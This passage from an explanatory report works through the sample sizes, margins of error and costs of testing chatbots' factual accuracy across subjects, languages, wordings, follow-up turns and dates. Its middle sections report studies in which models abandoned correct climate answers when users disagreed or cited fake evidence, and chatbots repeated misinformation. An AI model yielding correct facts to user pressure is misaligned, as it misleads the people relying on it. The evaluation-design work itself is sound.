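The formula assumes independent questions. Ten rewordings of "How much will the sea rise by 2100?" will tend to produce the same mistake, so they add much less information than ten different questions. Claims within one answer also tend to share errors. Kohli's formula for the effective votes of a panel of judges also works for claims. If an answer has 20 claims and the correlation between their errors is 0.2, they give about as much information as four independent claims. Twelve such answers contain 240 claims but give only as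 much information as about 50 independent ones, so the margin is about 11 points, compared with just over 5 points if all 240 were independent. Evaluators should therefore count questions, not claims, when deciding how large a test to run.

Comparing two models takes more questions than scoring one. If each model answers a different set of 246 questions, the margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 7 points, so a 5-point lead could easily be luck. Giving both models the same questions usually narrows that margin, because a hard question then lowers both scores.

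Checking more questions doesn't make the checker more accurate. DeepFact-Eval judged 83% of claims correctly in its own developers' test, and its mistakes wouldn't average out over 12,300 questions if they mostly went in one direction.

The next table combines these numbers for a single model, assuming an expert needs one hour per question to write a rubric. That figure is a guess, and probably low for difficult subjects.

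| | One subject | 50 subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Questions for a 5-point margin | 246 | 12,300 |
| Search fees with SAFE | $657 | $32,900 |
| Search fees with EAVer | $19 | $966 |
| Expert time for rubrics | 246 hours | 12,300 hours |

Writing the rubrics for 50 subjects would take one expert about six years at 2,000 working hours a year. Even at a modest $50 an hour, they would cost $615,000, many times the search fees of the most expensive checker. Better software can cut those fees by 97%, but it doesn't reduce the cost of the rubrics. Evaluators can reuse the rubrics for every model until the reference or the models' typical mistakes change.

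### Languages, wordings, follow-up turns and dates

People also ask the same question in different languages and wordings, argue with the reply, and come back a month later. Including all of this widens a test even if it covers no new subjects.

In November 2026, UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report that covered several of these dimensions. It used up to 33 models, nine datasets, 13 languages and 656 questions about climate policy, according to *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026).

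Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that five models averaged 88.6% in English on the language test. They did about as well in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but fell to 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. An English-only test would not have shown the ten-point gap for Swahili speakers, many of whom live in places hit hard by climate change.

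Finding such gaps takes a reasonably large sample in every language. If one model answered 246 different questions in English and 246 in Swahili, the margin of error on the difference would be about 6.5 points, enough to detect a ten-point gap but not the five-point gap between English and Hindi. Translating the same 246 questions into each language would narrow the margin, but someone has to check the translations, because errors caused by a bad translation can be mistaken for gaps in the model's knowledge. The checker also has to compare a Swahili answer with an English passage, or translate the answer first, and either step can introduce errors unrelated to the model's knowledge.

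The UNESCO and UCL researchers also challenged correct answers from 15 models. They first simply disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and accuracy fell by 31–35 percentage points. Roughly eight in ten of these changes came after the first disagreement.

A single follow-up turn would catch about 80% of the changes that the whole series caught, so an evaluator with a limited budget could push back once and use the savings to ask more questions. This would miss models that keep their answer after a plain objection but change it when shown a fake study.

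Combining languages with follow-up turns multiplies the work. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), a study of models' tendency to agree with the user (sycophancy), uses multiple-choice questions in six languages. It then applies four kinds of pressure in the same language, including doubting the answer without proposing another. Each question can produce six first answers and 24 answers under pressure, or 30 for every model.

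For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff then graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against benchmark answers that Full Fact had prepared. They used five criteria: factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

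Many of the answers were accurate, but some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current. Several also gave a single answer when the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a model's answers weren't consistent from one occasion to the next. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* explains that consistency also covers different wordings of a question, which is another reason the number of answers grows.

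Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces 1,540 answers per chatbot, and 7,700 grades if someone scores each answer on all five criteria. But because the same 22 questions are repeated, the answers can't show how a chatbot performs on British public affairs in general. If the correlation between a chatbot's answers to the same question on different days is 0.8, the 70 answers to each question provide about as much information as 1.2 independent questions, and all 1,540 provide about as much as 27.

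Repeating the test on different days shows whether the chatbot makes the same errors each time. If it gets 80% of questions right on one day, it may always fail on the same fifth of the questions, or it may fail on any question one day in five. A one-day test can't distinguish between these cases. A user can sometimes catch an occasional error by asking again, but not an error the chatbot makes every time.

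Repeating a test also makes sense when the facts change. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked chatbots about false claims before and after it published fact checks of them, and several models repeated misinformation both times. IPCC findings change only every few years, so daily tests would mostly waste money. For questions about sea level, it seems enough to repeat the test when a company updates its model or the IPCC publishes a new report, with a few daily repeats to measure how much the answers vary.

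Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Suppose an evaluator asks 246 questions on one subject in 13 languages, with three wordings, with and without a follow-up, on ten dates. One model would produce 191,880 answers, and checking them at 17.86 cents each would cost about $34,000.

Changing one thing at a time is much cheaper. The evaluator could run the 246 questions once in their standard form, then once for each of the 12 other languages, two other wordings, one follow-up and nine later dates. This takes 6,150 answers and costs about $1,100. This method can't reveal combined effects, such as a model changing its answer after the follow-up more often in Swahili than in English. If the separate results look worrying, the evaluator can test that combination separately.

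### Ways to economise

One way to spend less is to test more heavily where mistakes would do the most harm. Suppose 10% of the questions that people ask a medical chatbot concern drug doses, where a wrong answer could hurt someone. A random sample of 246 questions would include about 25 of them, giving a margin of about 16 points for the dose answers. If half the sample were about doses, that margin would fall to about 7 points, while the margin for the overall score would rise only from 5 points to 6.4.

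Evaluators must then weight the results to match what people actually ask. Suppose dose questions make up half the sample but only 10% of real questions. If the model passes on 60% of the dose questions and 85% of the others, its weighted score is 82.5%. A plain average would be 72.5%, which would make the model look much worse than most users would find it. Someone also has to decide in advance which questions are risky, and will miss some, such as a question about grapefruit juice from a person who hasn't yet mentioned their heart medicine.

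The same idea works within a single answer. A checker could always examine figures, dates and doses, and check only a sample of the background facts. This is much safer than picking claims at random.

Another option is to let a cheap model handle the easy claims. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) first gives each claim to a small entailment model and accepts its verdict only if it labels the claim as supported with confidence above 0.99. All other claims go to a larger, more expensive language model.

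The saving depends on how many claims the small model can settle. If MiniCheck settled half of the 13,000 test claims in LLM-AggreFact and GPT-4 checked the rest, the total cost would be about $54, compared with $107 for GPT-4 alone. But because the small model can only approve claims, each of its mistakes lets through an unsupported claim that GPT-4 never checks. If it were wrong about 2% of the 6,500 claims it settled, 130 unsupported claims would pass. If the full set contained 1,300 unsupported claims, that step alone would produce a false support rate of 10%.

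Developers can find out how often this happens by having experts review a sample. For example, one subject with 246 answers of 20 claims each has 4,920 claims. If 90% of them are supported, a checker that accepts 90% of the supported claims and 30% of the unsupported ones will accept about 4,133 claims and reject about 787.

If the experts reviewed only the 787 rejected claims, they would miss about 148 unsupported claims among the accepted ones. The model's score would rise, because they would find that more than half of the rejected claims were fine.

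A better plan is to give the experts 200 claims picked at random from each pile. They would find that roughly 44% of the rejected claims and 4% of the accepted ones lack support. Weighting these shares by pile size gives an estimate of the answers' true factual precision with a margin of about 2.4 points. At ten minutes per claim, reviewing 400 claims takes 67 hours, compared with 820 hours for all 4,920. This only works if the experts' labels are good, which the students in the DeepFact study showed isn't guaranteed. Having two experts label each claim would double the time but still take far less than a full review.

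Closed-form questions, such as multiple choice, are the cheapest to check because a program can grade the answers without extracting claims, searching or using a judge model.

In one important part of the UNESCO–UCL study, researchers asked models whether two climate policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects. Models averaged 33.8%, while guessing among the three options would give 33.3% (EconoTimes, *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies*, 2026). The researchers took the correct answers from En-ROADS, a climate simulator, which can supply answers for as many combinations of policies as anyone wants to test, without an expert writing a rubric for each. However, a model loses marks whenever its answer differs from that of En-ROADS, even if another simulator would give the same answer as the model.

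In another test, systems had to judge whether a piece of evidence supported or contradicted a scientific claim, so it was apparently closed-form too. The strongest systems got 71–77% right. The best models scored 88–96% on textbook-style questions. None of these percentages measures how often a chatbot's own explanation of climate policy contains an unsupported claim, so they aren't comparable with factual precision.

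Follow-up turns are also much easier to grade in closed form. If a model chooses the right option and then switches after the user objects, the program can record the change. In free text, a model might write "You may be right" and then repeat the IPCC's range correctly. A claim checker would mark the range correct but would not grade the concession, even though it might lead the user to think the figure was wrong.

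Evaluators could use closed-form questions to cover many subjects with little work and save free-form questions for where they seem most needed. With 50 subjects, they might run a closed-form test on all of them, then a free-form test with 246 questions per subject on the ten with the lowest scores. They should add perhaps five others chosen at random, because a model can pick the right sea-level range from a list and still leave out the emissions scenario when it writes its own answer. Testing 15 subjects instead of 50 would reduce the number of free-form answers from 12,300 to 3,690 and, at one hour per rubric, save more than 8,600 hours of expert time.
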